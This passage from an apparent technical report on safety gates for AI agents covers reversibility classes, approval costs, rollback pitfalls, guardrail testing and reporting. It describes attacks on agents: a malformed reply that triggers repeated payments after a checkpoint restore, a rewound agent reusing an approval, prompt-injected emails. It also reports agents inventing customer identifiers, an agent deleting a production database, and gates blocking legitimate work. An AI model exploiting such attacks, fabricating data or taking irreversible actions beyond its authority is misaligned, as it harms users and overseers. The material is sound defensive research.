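| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Reading a record | Act |
| R1, restorable | Putting the exact earlier state back | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then notify |
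| R2, compensable | A known action with a limited, predictable cost | Cancelling a booking for a fixed fee | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Changing who has access to a system | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Recovery is impossible | Publishing private data | Never act alone |

Exact restoration (R1) is possible only if someone recorded the earlier state in full, whoever the agent acts for can already write that state back without another person's help, and nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state. A public post fails the last condition even if the agent can delete it, because people may have read it.

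The class therefore depends on the circumstances as well as the tool. Waghmare and Sufi's classifier reads the arguments of each call, assigns the call the class of its most serious effect, and treats any call it doesn't recognise as R4. An operator can lower a file edit to R1 by setting up a backup, but the software must confirm that the backup exists before making the edit. A backup can't lower the class of a disclosure. The classes don't measure severity, since a compensable action may do serious harm before anyone compensates for it.

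Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. They labelled 333 of the tools R0, meaning they change nothing, and 115 of the other 203, or 57%, irreversible. These are draft labels, written with help from an AI system, and the only review so far gives reason to doubt them. In that review, Sufi rated 148 of the tools, mostly by approving an AI system's suggestions in batches. The ratings matched the draft labels for 75 tools, were higher for 67 and lower for six.

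The sample included every tool with a draft label of R1, the class that lets an agent make changes without asking. Only one of those 31 tools kept that label. Fifteen moved to R2, ten to R3 and five to R4. Some of the disagreement came from different assumptions about who might see a change or could reverse it, and some of the AI suggestions were mistaken. Still, an operator should test each R1 label before relying on it.

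The protocol has its own hints, which let developers mark a tool as read-only or destructive. Waghmare and Sufi translated these hints into their classes and got a different class for 118 of 481 tools. For 61 tools, the difference changed whether the gate would require approval. The hints cannot express compensation, so the translation put no tools in R2.

### How often the gate would ask

Waghmare and Sufi then replayed 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on AgentDojo and τ²-bench, and counted how often different gates would have required approval. Their own gate requires approval for anything in R2 to R4. It also tracks the session, so once the agent has read data, the gate treats any call that could send data out as irreversible, unless the destination is on an approved list.

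| What the gate asks about | Attackers' actions caught, of 29 | Requests for approval in 1,209 ordinary runs |
|---|---|---|
| High-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Every write | 18 | 1,895 |
| R2 to R4, with session tracking | 29 | 1,904 |

All 11 additional catches depended on treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak. When the researchers counted such visits as ordinary reading, the gate caught 18, the same as the gate that asks about every write. Attacks had succeeded in 47 runs, but the table includes only the 29 in which the researchers could identify the action responsible, so the perfect score is not a general rate of prevention.

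Sorting actions by reversibility led to no fewer approval requests than asking about every write. Both gates required approval about 1.6 times per ordinary run, and only 119 of the 770 runs that had originally succeeded would have finished without an approval request. Simulated file backups eliminated only one of the 1,904 requests. People who see that many prompts may start approving them out of habit, as Anthropic's testers did.

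Nobody has tested the classes on a live agent. The replay uses recorded runs, which stay the same even where the gate would have refused an action, so it can't show how much harm the gate would prevent or how many tasks the agent would still complete.

### When a rollback erases someone else's work

Waghmare and Sufi also tested recovery. In one experiment, an agent edited a text file and a colleague then edited another paragraph. Restoring the snapshot removed the agent's edit but also erased the colleague's work in all four versions of the test. A more careful program restored the snapshot only if the file hadn't changed since the agent's edit, so it left both edits in place. A three-way merge, which compares the snapshot, the agent's version and the current file, removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's. When both edits were on the same line, the merge stopped and left the decision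 to a person.

The same thing happened in a database. An agent created a table, another user added a row to it, and deleting the table to undo the agent's action also erased that row. The database matched its original state, so a test that checked only for that would have passed.

Git, the version-control system, produced a worse result. When a colleague committed after the agent, the usual command for undoing the last commit removed the colleague's commit from the history and left the agent's, though the colleague's file remained on disk. In a separate test, undoing a commit that completed a merge erased Git's record that a merge had been in progress.

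An undo command should therefore run only if a condition holds, as writes do in the environment check. For one database update, the researchers saved the old value and restored it only if the row still held the value the agent had written. This preserved later changes, including one to the same row, which was left for a person to resolve. In all these tests, the later change was complete before recovery began, so they don't cover changes still being made during the rollback.

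Recovery can also depend on details that a tool's name doesn't reveal. Reopening a closed browser tab brought back unsaved text from a simple text box in the tested versions of Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. All three lost unsaved text from a rich-text editor.

### Searching for an inverse before acting

POLAR, the system that Kang and colleagues built, tries to find a way back before it lets the agent act. For each tool that changes something, a person writes down which tool could reverse it, how confident they are in that entry, w, and what share of the value the reversal would lose, l. When the agent proposes one or more calls, POLAR starts from the last and looks for an inverse of each. A compensating step scores

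w × (1 − l)

and the whole sequence gets the score of its weakest step. POLAR blocks anything below 0.80. If the confidence is 0.9 and the reversal loses 20% of the value, the score is 0.72 and the agent can't go ahead. Waghmare and Sufi's classifier looks up a declared class instead, so it doesn't produce a proposed recovery path for a person to inspect.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on the airline, retail and telecom tasks of τ²-bench. The average task score, which runs from 0 to 1, rose in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and task type. On airline tasks, it rose by 0.11 to 0.18 for four of the models. On retail tasks, gpt-oss-120B's score fell from 0.455 to 0.213. POLAR often blocked returns and exchanges there, which customers may legitimately want.

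Even the airline gains may have little to do with the search. Kang and colleagues also tested a version of POLAR that counts only exact inverses. None of the airline tools has one, so this version refused nearly every change, yet the score rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. Refusing is sometimes the right answer in these tasks, which would explain how POLAR can do well while blocking almost everything. POLAR also never carries out the recovery paths it finds, so the experiment doesn't show that they would work.

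### Why a restored agent can pay twice

The previous section's bank transfer could debit the sender twice if the agent's software restarted from an old checkpoint. Payment services guard against this by asking for a unique reference with each request and ignoring a second request with the same one. An ordinary program usually reuses the reference when it restarts, but a language model may write a new one, and the service would then treat the repeated request as a new payment.

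*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that sends Bob $500 and then asks a service run by Bob to confirm the receipt. Bob's service returns a malformed reply that crashes the agent. The software restores the checkpoint from before the payment, the agent generates a new payment reference, and the bank sends another $500. Bob can repeat the trick. In the paper's experiment, which ran Claude Code with the model Qwen3-32B and a simulated bank, the agent paid twice in all ten runs with a restore and in none of the ten without one.

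Restoring a checkpoint can also bring back a used approval. Suppose an employee gets a manager's permission to delete one customer's data, lets the agent do it, and then rewinds the agent to the moment after the approval. The agent has the approval token again and no record of using it, so the employee tells it to delete a different customer's data. The second deletion succeeded in both attempts when the simulated service checked only the token's signature, but failed when the service kept its own list of used tokens.

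ACRFence would sit between the agent and its tools and log irreversible calls. A rollback would leave this log unchanged. After a restore, a language model would compare each new call with the log, ignoring details such as reference numbers and timestamps. If the new call had the same purpose as a logged one, ACRFence would return the recorded reply without running the call. The agent would receive the bank's original confirmation, and Bob would get $500 only once. If the recipient or another important detail had changed, ACRFence would block the call until someone explicitly started a new branch of the task.

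Zheng, Yang and colleagues have tested the attacks but haven't yet built the defence. Its comparison step uses a model to judge whether two requests match, so it could mistake a repeated payment for a new one, or a new one for a repeat. If the steps are fixed in advance, ordinary code can avoid that judgement by deriving the reference from the task and the step number, which gives both attempts the same reference.

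### Leaving irreversible steps until last

Zhai and colleagues show that some losses are unavoidable once an agent has acted. If a compensable action conflicts with what the user now wants, someone has to bear the loss involved in compensating for it. If an irreversible action conflicts with the new request, the agent can't fully satisfy that request. This follows almost directly from the definitions, but it is useful because it implies that a better order of steps can often prevent these losses, while a better model can't remove them after the fact.

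Suppose an agent has to move a workshop for 200 people to a new date:

| Step | Class | What to undo if this step fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the list of attendees | R0 | Nothing |
| 2. Update the programme in a private file | R1 | Nothing, if the file is unchanged |
| 3. Reserve a room for the new date | R2 | Restore the programme |
| 4. Cancel the old room, which only the venue's manager can reinstate | R3 | Cancel the new room for $40 and restore the programme |
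| 5. Email the new date to everyone | R4 | Try again before undoing anything |

If the agent emailed everyone first and then found no room, 200 people would have the wrong date and might already have changed their travel plans. In the order above, the same failure only requires restoring a file. A natural point for the gate to request approval is just before step 4, when the new room is confirmed and nothing hard to undo has happened. Once some of the emails have gone out, finishing the job is usually better than trying to undo it.

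If the user changes the request partway through, Zhai and colleagues have the agent return to the point just before the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new request. A user who asks for a larger room after step 3 would lose only the room reservation. In 1,008 runs with DeepSeek-V3 and simulated tools, this produced results about as good as starting again and discarded 14.6 times fewer completed steps.

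If a task has two irreversible steps, and completing only one would cause the same damage whichever it was, the agent should start with the step more likely to fail. Suppose one step fails 10% of the time and the other 1%, independently. If the agent starts with the riskier step, the chance that the first step succeeds and the second fails is 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.9%. In the opposite order, it is 0.99 × 0.10 = 9.9%.

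An agent can't always choose the order of its steps. It may have to pay a deposit before it can learn whether a supplier will accept the job. Delaying a step also gives the facts it depends on more time to change, so the gate should check them again just before the agent acts.

### When approval is worth its cost

A review is worthwhile when it prevents more expected loss than it costs. If p is the chance that the action is wrong, L the loss if it is, and c the cost of a review that catches every error, the gate should ask when

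p × L > c

Suppose the agent is wrong 2% of the time and a review costs $5. A review is then worthwhile when a mistake could lose more than $250, because the expected loss exceeds $5. An action that could lose $50 has an expected loss of $1, while one that could lose $5,000 has an expected loss of $100.

Real reviewers miss some errors. If they caught only 13.6% of them, the rate at which Anthropic's testers blocked a dangerous command, the break-even loss would rise to about $1,840. Reviewing the $5,000 action would still be worthwhile, though by a much smaller margin.

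Reversibility enters the calculation through L. Suppose the $5,000 loss comes from deleting data, and restoring a backup costs $50. If the restoration fails with probability r, the expected loss from a wrong deletion is

L = (1 − r) × $50 + r × $5,000

If the backup fails 1% of the time, L is about $100 and the gate doesn't need to request review. If it fails 10% of the time, L is $545 and the gate should request review, assuming a perfect reviewer. Review becomes worthwhile at a failure rate of about 4%, so the decision can depend on whether anyone has tested the backup.

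Money is a poor measure of some losses, such as an injury or the exposure of medical records. When an action could cause such a loss, always requiring approval is safer than relying on an estimate of L.

### What recovery at PocketOS would have required

The three conditions for exact restoration explain why PocketOS's recovery was so difficult. The company needed a recent copy of its data, and Railway had one off site, but only people at Railway could restore it. That puts the deletion in R3 at best. Tom's Hardware reproduces Crane's message announcing the recovery, dated 27 April, three days after the deletion. By then, customers had arrived to find no record of their bookings, which restoring the data could not undo.

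Restoring the data also had to preserve later work. If the rental firms had entered the bookings they rebuilt on Saturday into a temporary database, replacing that database with Friday's copy would have erased those bookings, as in Waghmare and Sufi's file experiment.

Railway knew that volumes deleted through its API could not be recovered. An employee explained this in Railway's *Postgress volume lost* (2026) after another customer lost a volume on 13 April. On 1 May, Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced that the dashboard's 48-hour recovery window now also covered deletions made through the API. Abdelwahab adds that Railway also delays deleting the backups.

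With that window in place, PocketOS could probably have restored its database on Saturday morning, when the rental firms noticed the loss. The window wouldn't help a customer who didn't open a volume for a week, so PocketOS would still need a recent copy elsewhere, under credentials that the agent couldn't find, and a practised way to merge that copy with whatever people had entered since.

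## Testing the assembled system

The assembled system can fail even if every check works on its own. An action may reach the outside world without passing through the gate, or an agent may respond to a refusal in a way no earlier test covered. The tests below start with the gate's coverage, because error rates measured at the gate don't apply to actions that bypass it.

### Looking for a way around the gate

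The tester picks a harmless action that the policy forbids, such as writing a marker file to a protected folder, then tries it through every route open to the agent: the named tool, the shell, a script, a direct web request, a second agent, and any credential the agent can access. The tester should make these attempts directly rather than wait for the agent to try them.

Next, the tester compares the gate's log with records from the systems where effects occur, such as the operating system, the database and the cloud provider. These records are needed because the gate can't log an action it never received. Any effect without a matching decision to allow it is a failure, and the designer should close the route that produced it before testing continues. At PocketOS, this test would have meant using the domain token to delete an empty volume through Railway's API.

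### One fault for each check

For each check, the tester creates faults that only that check should catch. Otherwise another check may block the action and hide the failure.

| Check | Care-home robot | Office or coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The plan takes the robot through a bathroom with its cameras on | The agent proposes deleting test data that nobody asked it to delete |
| Environment | Staff close Room 15 after the intent check has approved the visit | An administrator lowers the refund limit after the agent has read it |
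| Trajectory | A person steps into the robot's path | The agent reads customer records, then includes them in an otherwise permitted email |

The tester should also break the checks themselves, for example by disconnecting a sensor, deleting a field from a record or making a judge time out. The system fails the test if the forbidden action takes effect, or if a broken check lets a high-risk action through. It also fails if the wrong check blocks the action, since that protection may be accidental. Even if a check catches all 30 independent faults in a test, its true miss rate could be about 10%.

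Some of the faults used in testing should be ones the written rules don't cover. *LabGuard* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) turned laboratory safety rules into monitors for a simulated robot and tested them on 70 unsafe scenarios. Even with every rule translated correctly, the monitors caught only 54. The other 16 needed kinds of monitor that didn't exist, such as one for reactions that give off heat. A test limited to hazards the monitors covered would have given a catch rate of 100% instead of 77%.

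### Removing one check at a time

The tester then repeats the same faults with one check switched off. If harm doesn't increase, the check may be useless, or another check may cover the same hazard. At PocketOS, for example, the intent and environment checks would have covered the same hazard. Testing all eight on-off combinations of three checks reveals such overlaps. A check fails the test if switching it off never increases harm, whichever of the others are running.

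No experiment published by early December 2026 appears to have removed the intent, environment and trajectory checks one at a time from the same system. Several experiments come close, but none directly tests the claim by Bensalem and colleagues that all three checks are necessary.

*SecureGARD* (2026) describes a guardrail with checks similar to the intent and environment checks, but no trajectory check. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, none of 477 attacks on AgentDojo tasks succeeded. About eight (1.7%) succeeded without the rule that ties changes to the user's goal, and one (0.21%) succeeded without the checks on the current state. AgentDojo tests prompt injection, so it exercises a goal check much more than an environment check.

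Much of SecureGARD's protection may come from a different component, which altered tool results in 421 of the 477 runs before the agent read them. In 26 runs, the system still executed an action that matched the attacker's goal. None of these actions completed the attack, so a tester who counted only successful attacks would miss them.

Yang, Ji and colleagues tested modules more like the robot's three checks, but switched them on one at a time instead of removing them. In a pouring task with a deliberately poor controller, the robot committed 2.8 violations per episode with no modules, 0.9 with only a filter on its motion, and between 1.5 and 2.1 with only the planning module or only the chemical-state module. With all the modules on, it committed 0.6. The test doesn't show how much each module adds once the others are running, and each version ran for only 30 episodes.

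In other experiments, researchers removed one kind of information from a guardrail. DreamGuard became less accurate when Lin and colleagues removed its prediction. *MobileGrail* (2026) describes a guardrail for agents that operate phones. Without a record of the task, the guardrail intercepted 73.1% of unsafe behaviour instead of 82.8%, and its false blocks rose from 20.5% to 31.9%. The researchers also tested 35 pairs of cases in which the same action was authorised in one case and unauthorised in the other. The guardrail judged both cases correctly in 22 pairs with the task record and in 7 without it.

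*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a fuller removal study, on 1,167 paired cases, of a system whose components track data flow and check each effect against the user's authority. Most of the security gain came from checking effects. *NRT-Bench* (2026) is also suitable for removal studies because it simulates a control room with ten optional guardrail layers that testers can switch separately. *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (2026) sets out a plan for switching off one layer at a time but leaves the full study to future work.

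### Why recorded runs are not enough

Replaying recorded runs is an easy way to find false blocks. Zheng, Long and colleagues cite one such study, by Katsaros, in which generic rules fired on 29.3% of harmless runs. But replay can't show how a live agent would respond to a block, such as by trying a different action.

Ray shows why this matters with two imaginary systems, A and B, in which an agent proposes two actions. The judge gives every action the same score, so it can't distinguish violations from compliant actions. In both, the first action is a violation with probability q, and if the gate allows the first, the second is always compliant. Recordings made without a gate therefore look the same for both systems.

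The systems differ only after a block. In A, the second action is still compliant. In B, the agent proposes a new violation with probability p. A gate that must prevent every violation has to block the first action in both systems, but it has to block the second only in B. The expected numbers of compliant actions blocked are

A: 1 − q
B: (1 − q) + (1 − p)

If q is 0.1 and p is 0.5, these come to 0.9 and 1.4. A designer who has only the recordings and the judge's scores can't tell which value to expect, or whether blocking the first action is enough to keep the system safe.

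### The same tasks with and without the gate

The remedy is to run a live agent on the same tasks with and without the gate. Ray did this with a 7-billion-parameter agent and 949 attacked AgentDojo episodes per condition:

| Gate | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 | 25.4% |
| 7-billion-parameter judge | 12% | 30 | 24.3% |
| 3-billion-parameter judge | 78% | 4 | 18.0% |

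The smaller judge prevented most of the attacks, but it did so by blocking most of the agent's calls. In the 560 office episodes, where no attack succeeded even without a gate, it still blocked 85% of the calls, and task success fell from 26.4% to 16.3%. The larger judge reduced successful attacks from 45 to 30, but the difference was not statistically significant. Gemma-2-9B, the reference judge in Ray's static tests, did not significantly reduce attacks at any of three thresholds.

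In a second experiment, Ray paired the results for the 389 episodes from the other three groups of tasks. With the smaller judge, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and 5 succeeded only with it. With the larger judge, the numbers were 29 and 22.

Ray treats the attacks that succeeded only with the gate as proof that blocking changed the agent's later behaviour. That is plausible, but the counts alone don't prove it, because outcomes also varied without a gate. On the same 389 episodes, 45 attacks succeeded against the ungated agent in the first experiment and 38 in the second. A tester should run the ungated agent at least twice to measure this variation.

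The gate fails if the rate of harm is above its limit or the rate of safe task completion is below its limit, with both limits set before the test. It also fails if the number of harms that occur only with the gate is higher than ordinary variation between runs would explain.

### The verifier tax

Dantas and colleagues use "verifier tax" to mean the gap between blocking unsafe actions and finishing tasks safely. The experiment behind it, in which a guardrail blocked 94% of unsafe actions, is from *The Verifier Tax* by Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026). They used the term instead for the extra computation and conversation that a verifier requires.

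They tested two open-weight models on airline and retail tasks from τ-bench, the forerunner of τ²-bench. In the baseline, the agent's tool calls ran immediately. In the guarded version, the same model also planned each step and checked each call against the company's rules. It sent rejected calls back with a reason. A run counted as a safe success only if it reached the correct final state without breaking a rule:

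| Model and tasks | Success without verifier | Success with verifier | Safe success without | Safe success with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

Safe success was already close to zero, and the verifier did not reduce it. The largest change was an increase from one safe success to seven in GLM-4-9B's 150 airline runs.

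The main obstacle was agents making up identifiers. When one customer was reluctant to share personal details, the unguarded agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The tool accepted this, and the agent completed the task. Sah and colleagues report fabricated data in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail runs. They also report that the verifier intercepted 94.1% of forbidden calls for the same model and tasks. These figures are hard to reconcile unless the second excludes fabrications that the verifier didn't recognise.

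They conclude that agents rarely recover from a block. But runs with a rejection and no tool error succeeded 18.7% of the time, compared with 21.3% for runs with neither. Most failures after a block may therefore have happened because these models were weak at the tasks. The verifier also accepted an agent's last proposal after three rejections in a row. This happened in only 28 of 1,980 runs, and ending those runs instead would have changed just one success to a failure.

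The guarded version used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as the baseline, but that count includes tokens used by the planner as well as the verifier. Dantas and colleagues note that the finding rests on a single study and needs independent replication.

### Why some guardrails raise task success

Other guardrails have very different effects on ordinary work:

| Guardrail and agent | Ordinary tasks completed, without and with | Successful attacks, without and with |
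|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec, Claude Code with GLM-5 | 82.9% → 58.1% | 47.7% → 29.4% |
| SkillSonar, Claude Code with GLM-5 | 82.9% → 81.5% | 47.7% → 10.4% |
| SecureGARD, GPT-4o-mini | 67.4% → 58.8% | 27.3% → 0% |
| SecureGARD, Qwen3.8-Flash | 87.3% → 61.4% | 2.8% → 0% |

The first two rows come from *Defense-as-Skill* (2026), which compares the guardrails on the same agent and tasks. The difference between the two rows is therefore due to the guardrails, including how well the researchers adapted AgentSpec to Claude Code.

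How much a guardrail helps also depends on how vulnerable the agent is without it. Attacks often worked on GPT-4o-mini, and SecureGARD raised its success rate on attacked tasks from 37.3% to 61.6%. Attacks rarely worked on Qwen3.8-Flash, so there was little for the guardrail to improve. With SecureGARD, its success rate on attacked tasks stayed at about 70%, while its success rate on ordinary tasks fell by 26 percentage points.

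How much a gate helps also depends on the task. Reddy and colleagues found that a gate can raise task success when the tools silently accept forbidden changes, but helps less when the tools already reject them.

An agent needs a way to continue after a block. In an example from *SecureGARD*, a user asks an agent to send a payroll file to Dora, and a hostile email gives a false address for her and claims that someone has already verified it. SecureGARD holds the message and identifies the missing fact, a verified address. The agent looks Dora up in the contacts and finds a different address, so SecureGARD forbids the original message. Removing this recovery process lowered ordinary task success by 8.3 points and left attack success at zero.

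Explanations had a similar benefit in ActPlane, and Soteria gives the agent a checked plan to return to. LeanGuard, by Sankar and colleagues, can repair some rejected calls and prove that the repaired version complies. *HARDE* (2026) reports that a separate feedback module helped agents recover from blocked actions.

### Time and cost

The reruns should also measure delay. Published figures differ by a factor of more than a million between simple rules and model judges:

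| Type of check | Example | Added time or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule on a tool call | NOMOS | 3 microseconds per decision |
| Condition inside a database write | Fact guard | Under 0.2 milliseconds |
| Rule with a programmed condition | AgentSpec | 1 to 3 milliseconds |
| Small learned predictor | DreamGuard | About 25 milliseconds |
| Live check and temporary credential | He and Yu's broker | 28 to 137 milliseconds per change |
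| Monitor in the operating system | ActPlane | 1.9% to 8.4% more running time |
| Language-model judge | Guardrails compared with DreamGuard | Several seconds per check |
| Planner and verifier | Sah and colleagues | 2.0 to 2.8 times the tokens |

These measurements come from different machines and tasks, so only the large differences are informative. Over 300 calls, a check that takes 25 milliseconds adds 7.5 seconds, while a judge that takes five seconds adds 25 minutes. A robot that updates its motion 20 times a second has only 50 milliseconds for each step, which is too short to run a language-model judge at every update.

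A guardrail can also slow an agent by changing what the agent does. In the pouring test by Yang, Ji and colleagues, the full system lengthened the average episode from 24.1 to 27.4 seconds. The time per step stayed at about 50 milliseconds, so nearly all the delay came from episodes taking more steps.

Some runs can use far more tokens than the average suggests. With the policy verifier, GLM-4-9B used an average of about 129,000 tokens per airline run, but one run in twenty used 335,000 or more. A tester should also count timeouts, since a check that never returns a verdict either blocks useful work or, if it fails open, provides no protection.

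### Rehearsing a halt and a restoration

In the last test, the tester starts a job with several steps, such as the transfer between two banks, and halts it at a different point in each run. One run should halt between the debit and the credit, and another after the agent has passed work to a second agent. The tester then checks records kept outside the agent to see when its last effect occurred. The system fails if anything happens after the time limit, if a process restarts by itself, or if the job stops in a state the designer didn't plan for.

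The tester should also check what the system reports after a halt. The system fails the test if it reports a result from a halted run as though the run had finished. Wang, Wen and colleagues examined 58 failed runs of one multi-agent system. In 26 of them, the model provider's content filter stopped the controlling agent, and the surrounding software then returned a final answer that no agent had written.

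To rehearse a restoration, the tester lets the agent make a change, has a colleague make another, and then undoes the agent's change. The restoration fails if it erases the colleague's work, repeats a payment, makes a used approval valid again, or takes longer than the organisation can tolerate. *AgentRewind* (2026) tests some versions that restore only the agent's context and others that restore only its workspace, using 82 tasks. A tester can run the same comparison to find out whether recovery needs both.

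The test should then let the restored agent continue the task, because it may repeat its mistake. Wang, Wen and colleagues had a language model analyse 95 failed runs. According to that analysis, restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 runs, but in 56 the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would follow again.

The designer can add a rule after each incident. *AIR* (2026) describes a system that does this automatically. On 100 coding tasks, incidents fell from 54 in the first round to 6 in the second and none in the third. The rounds appear to have reused the same tasks, so a tester should also run new, ordinary tasks to find out what the added rules block needlessly.

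### What a safety report should contain

The main result should be the safe success rate, which Dantas and colleagues define as

safe success rate = tasks completed correctly without a violation / all tasks

The report should also give the rates of unsafe success, safe failure and unsafe failure. Otherwise a reader can't tell an agent that stops safely from one that does damage and then fails.

Test results must come from the configuration that the organisation will use. Li and colleagues prove guarantees for one version of PACE but test only another, which can restore a blocked call or repair a call without certifying the final call again.

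Ray proposes a minimum standard for reporting the policy, the error rates, the effects of blocking and the basis for any statistical guarantee. With the results of the other tests, a credible report would include:

| Subject | Figures and details to report |
|---|---|
| Scope | Model and guardrail versions, policies, tools, task mix, and the facts the gate trusts |
| Coverage | Routes tested, and effects that had no matching gate decision |
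| Errors | Misses and false blocks for each check at the threshold in use, with the number of cases and the uncertainty |
| Guarantees | The data used for calibration, and how far an attacker can change what the judge reads |
| Live results | All four task outcomes with and without the gate, harms that occurred only with it, and the variation between ungated runs |
| Contribution of each check | Harm and task success for every combination of checks |
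| Burden | Blocks and approval requests per ordinary task, and how often the agent recovered |
| Cost | Median and 95th-percentile delay, tokens used, and timeouts |
| Recovery | Time to halt, effects after the halt, restoration failures, and other people's work lost |

For each harmful run, the report should also identify what went wrong. *AIRGuard* (2026) separates attacks that bypassed the defence from those that never triggered it and those that continued after a partial block. The fix for the first is to move the gate, for the second to improve the check, and for the third to respond more strongly after the block.
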